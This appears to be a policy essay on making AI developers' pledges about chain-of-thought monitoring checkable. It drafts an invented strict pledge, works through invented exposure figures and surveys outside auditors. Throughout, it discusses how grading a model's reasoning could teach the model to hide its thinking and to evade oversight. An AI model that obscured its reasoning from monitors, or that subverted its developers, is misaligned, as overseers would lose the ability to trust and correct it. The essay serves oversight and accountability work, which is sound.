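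Graders work while the model is still in training, so a developer could expose the model's reasoning to them for months before these legal duties applied. If the law affects this practice at all, it probably does so indirectly. A company that has to assess whether a model might escape oversight needs a way to see what the model is doing, and readable reasoning is one of the easiest. The Stack noted that observing a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes, so a developer may find its legal duties harder to meet if its models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

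OpenAI also wrote that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Those practices come from its own safety framework, which it was rewriting by August. OpenAI could drop them, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

OpenAI has since asked for stronger rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. A national law would also bind OpenAI's American rivals, and it could favour OpenAI for the same reason that mature software firms were comfortable with the attestation form.

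Lehane wants the rules to be "capability-based", applying to a model based on what it can do. Such a law could require tests, security and incident reports from every developer of a powerful model but still let each one decide what its graders may read.

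## What would a pledge on alignment training need to say to be checkable?

A pledge to keep graders from reading a model's chain of thought would be a good test case. Anthropic and OpenAI already try to follow this practice, and someone with the right records could look up whether a grader received the reasoning.

### Two versions of the same promise

Both texts below are invented. A version in the loose style of CISA's 2024 pledge might read:

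> Within one year of signing, the company will make a good-faith effort to show measurable progress in keeping its models' reasoning readable. It could do so by reducing how often graders see the chain of thought, publishing research on the subject or explaining its approach in a blog post. If it makes no progress, it should share what it tried.

A company that trained every one of its models against its reasoning could keep this promise by publishing a paper about the results. A strict version might read:

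1. Runs covered: every reinforcement learning run begun on or after 1 January 2027 that changes a model which the company releases, or which its own staff use for work.
2. Promise: no grader whose scores affect training will receive any of the chain of thought. Staff will log every other change they make to training because of something they read in the reasoning.
3. Measure: the share of episodes in which a grader received any of the reasoning, out of all episodes in all covered runs. (An episode is one attempt at a training task.) The company will also give the share for each run and each kind of task, and will keep the overall share below 0.1 percent.
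4. Baseline: the same figure for 2026, published by 31 March 2027.
5. Dates: a public report within 60 days of the end of each half-year.
6. Evidence: the company will keep, for two years, its grader code and the exact text that graders received in at least one episode of each kind of task in each run.
7. Checker: an outside organisation that does no other business with the company will inspect this evidence, choose further samples and publish its findings without needing approval. The company may redact trade secrets, but the checker may say what the redactions stop readers from judging.
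8. Exceptions: the company will log deliberate exceptions before a run starts and accidental ones within 14 days of finding them, and will name the models affected.
9. Leaving: a company that drops the promise will give 90 days' public notice with its reasons, and will name every later model that it trains without the promise.
10. Expiry: the promise ends after two years unless the signers renew it, following a review of whether their models' reasoning has stayed readable.

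The logging rule in clause 2 addresses a loophole that Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes. Staff might notice alarming reasoning during training and respond by adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Although no grader has read the chain of thought and each response may be sensible, after enough rounds the result is hard to tell apart from training directly against the chain of thought. Apollo says nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable, so the clause requires a record of the practice instead of banning it.

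### A worked example

Suppose a company signs the strict version and publishes its first half-yearly report, with the following invented numbers. The company had 40 covered runs of a million episodes each. In three of those runs, a grader accidentally received the model's reasoning, which affected 800,000 episodes, or 2 percent of the total. The baseline for 2026 was 6 percent.

A reader could conclude that the company exceeded its limit by a factor of 20 but cut exposure by two thirds. Researchers could also use the exceptions log to see which models' reasoning to trust less.

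The fixed denominator matters because the company could otherwise have described the same events in several ways, all of them true.

| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Affected episodes, out of all 40 runs | 2% |
| Affected episodes, out of the three affected runs | about 27% |
| Affected runs, out of 40 | 7.5% |
| Affected runs, if 160 small trial runs also count | 1.5% |

The 37 runs with no reported exposure are harder to judge. Suppose the checker picks 300 of their episodes at random, reads what the grader received and finds no reasoning. By the rule of three, exposure in those runs could still be as high as 1 percent, or 370,000 episodes, which would bring the true total to nearly 1.2 million instead of 800,000.

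Clause 6 asks for an episode from each kind of task because exposure usually comes from a mistake in setting up the grading for one kind. If that kind supplies 0.01 percent of the episodes, a random sample of 500 has a 95 percent chance of missing it. If there are 500 kinds of task, a sample of 500 with one episode from each would catch any mistake that affects every episode of its kind.

Across 40 runs that is 20,000 episodes, too many for people to read. But Redwood Research has suggested an automatic check, in which software edits only the reasoning in a recorded episode and tests whether the score changes. This check would still miss a mistake that exposes the reasoning only occasionally.

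None of this would show whether the exposure taught the models to hide anything. The company could help by scoring the exposed episodes again with the reasoning removed. Redwood, in its review of OpenAI's lapse, proposed dividing the average change in score by the normal spread of scores. If scores usually vary by about 2 points and seeing the reasoning moves them by 0.02, the effect is 1 percent of the spread. Even an effect that small might be harmful when repeated 800,000 times.

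Real companies would also withhold some facts, probably including the figure of a million episodes per run. Redwood described three ways to treat such gaps. A reader can assume that the missing facts support the company, ignore any claim made without evidence, or assume that the company published only what suited it. If the company in this example claimed without data that the exposure had "no measurable effect", the first reader would accept this, the second would learn nothing from it, and the third would suspect that the company had found an effect. An outside checker who had seen the data could bring the three readers' views much closer together.

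The reader also couldn't conclude that this company is worse than a rival that reports no exposure, unless a checker has sampled the rival's runs too.

### What each clause rests on, and what it costs

| Clause | Software experience in its favour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | Pledge signers chose which products to report on | Tracking every run, including minor ones |
| Logging other changes | Suppliers' attestations covered processes that outsiders couldn't see | Staff time in the middle of training |
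| Measure | Signers' MFA figures counted different groups of people | A public number that rivals can quote |
| Baseline | Google's and Microsoft's reports began before they signed | Searching old training records |
| Dates | Neither Adobe nor F5 put dates in its roadmap | Missed deadlines become public |
| Evidence | A signature alone satisfied the attestation rule | Storage, and some risk of leaks |
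| Checker | The outside review that CISA wanted never appeared | Money, and access to trade secrets |
| Exceptions | The government kept suppliers' attestations private | Embarrassment for companies that look hardest |
| Leaving | One memo ended the attestation rule | Companies may hesitate to sign |
| Expiry | The pledge still had its original goals two years later | Signers can leave quietly when it lapses |

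Software security already has a model for the evidence clause. A guide from CIS, a security non-profit, and SAFECode, an industry group, matches each secure development practice to records that an assessor can inspect (CIS and SAFECode, 2026).

Companies will probably object most to the risk to trade secrets. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that a person could leak in a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm. Most of what this checker needs is valuable only in bulk, so the company can have the checker read it on its own computers and limit how much data leaves them. Grader code may reveal something about how the company trains its models, and the usual protection for that is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo also suggests starting with older runs, where a leak would matter less, and a half-yearly report mostly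 covers finished runs.

A pledge could also raise problems under competition law, because rivals who agree on how to make their products can break it even if they never discuss prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the design of systems that clean diesel exhaust. A promise meant to keep AI models safe would be much easier to defend than that agreement, which held back a technology that would have helped the public. But if developers agreed together to give up a training method that makes models better, a regulator or an excluded rival might still challenge them. Developers could reduce the risk by signing the text separately, sending their figures to the checker and not to their rivals, and never discussing prices or release dates. CISA's pledge worked roughly like this, since each company made its own promise and chose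 its own methods.

The practice might also prove useless. Little money would be wasted, since accidental exposure is cheap to prevent, but false reassurance would do more harm. A company could report zero exposure for two years while its models' reasoning became impossible to follow for other reasons, so the review in clause 10 assesses readability rather than exposure. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) doubt the whole approach of monitoring reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

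A ban could also stop researchers from finding out when grading the reasoning does harm. Clause 1 therefore exempts experimental models that nobody uses, so a company could still run the kind of deliberate test that OpenAI ran after its lapse.

The pledge shouldn't delay releases much. OpenAI wrote in November that its new safety cases and stricter evidence requirements slow its releases. Apollo points out that outsiders can examine a training run while it is under way, whereas tests of a finished model delay its launch.

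### Who could do the checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside checks into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and this was the best they had achieved by January 2026. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The strict text needs about the second-lowest level, at which auditors see more private information and depend less on the company's statements.

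METR probably comes closest to that at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. It should therefore be able to check what graders received, but not whether a new model design had made reasoning harder to read, which some experts worry about more.

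Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Clause 7 would rule Accenture out. A group of evaluators has made the same argument in an open letter.

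OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blogger's detailed commentary, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What OpenAI will let it examine | Could it check the strict promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training, over four months | Partly, and best placed of the four |
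| METR | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | For that run, if the records include what graders received |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, over six weeks | No |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No |

As thezvi points out, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo will examine a closely related question, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this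 kind of help from testing a developer's safety claims with the assessor's own methods.

Critics want the assessors to have more contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This matters for the exceptions clause because, if an engineer notices that a grader can read the reasoning and nobody logs it, the evidence may exist only in a chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

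Time also limits outside checks. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than human researchers'. The check on graders is narrower than such an investigation and easier to automate.

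Government testers depend less on developers' goodwill for their funding, but they mostly don't check how models were trained. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British institute's evaluations as measuring what potentially risky AI systems can do. No test of a finished model would show what a grader read during training, but an institute could check this if a developer gave it the training records.

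An accredited profession of AI auditors would suit the task better. Brundage and colleagues recommended creating one, overseen by a body like the one that supervises companies' financial auditors in the US. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms would have prevented OpenAI from giving each of its four assessors a different deal.

### Would anyone sign the strict version?

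Supporters of a loosely worded pledge can point to CISA's, which drew 367 signers after the agency softened it. Some signers also began reporting their progress regularly. CISA's progress page listed nine companies in mid-2025, and a fuller version adds Microsoft, Citrix, Rubrik and Beyond Identity and has four posts from Cloudflare instead of one.

AI developers have given outside reviewers more access without any strictly worded pledge. METR's list of its own work shows that it reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in October 2025. By March 2026 Anthropic was giving METR an unredacted report to assess, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes. Over roughly the same weeks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).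 Seven months later METR had desks at Anthropic. If companies had faced a demand for desks in 2025, they might well have refused to give any access.

Anthropic appears to have reported this lapse again in August, since the contents list of *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) includes a section on exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

Companies have also backed away from strict promises. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. A modest pledge that companies keep may do more good than a strict one they abandon as soon as it becomes expensive.

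This is a strong case, but some of the evidence could have another explanation. The biggest step towards openness came after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when developers were under heavy public and political pressure, so earlier habits may have had little to do with it. Pausing development is also far more burdensome than fixing a grader, so the retreat from pause pledges is weak evidence about less burdensome practices. Outsiders noticed that retreat because the pledges were specific enough for them to tell when a developer had broken one.

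OpenAI's promise to its outside evaluators is a smaller example of the same thing. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". When the company published narrower terms in November, critics measured them against that phrase within a day. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why those negotiations were happening at all, given the promise. But Altman hadn't defined the phrase, so OpenAI could present the programme as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company tied the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed that month.

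The number of developers who sign matters too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two of five leading developers would sign the strict text and change their practice, while all five would sign the loose one. The loose text does better only if more than 40 percent of its signers, meaning at least three of the five, change their practice. Nobody has shown that CISA's pledge came near that rate. AI developers might do better than software firms because more people are watching them.

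A pledge could also set strict rules for counting while being lenient about results. Signers would accept the definitions, baseline, dates and exceptions log, but wouldn't promise to stay below 0.1 percent. A developer with a poor record could then sign without immediately breaking the pledge, and outsiders could still compare the figures. The original text could set a date in the second year for the checker to start, because CISA planned to toughen its pledge later and never did.

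Some companies that would sign a weaker pledge would not sign this version, and it would not stop a developer that counts honestly from continuing to expose its models' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI would give up little by signing, since both have already published exposure figures for individual models. Asking Google, Meta and xAI for the same figures would better test whether the compromise could spread.
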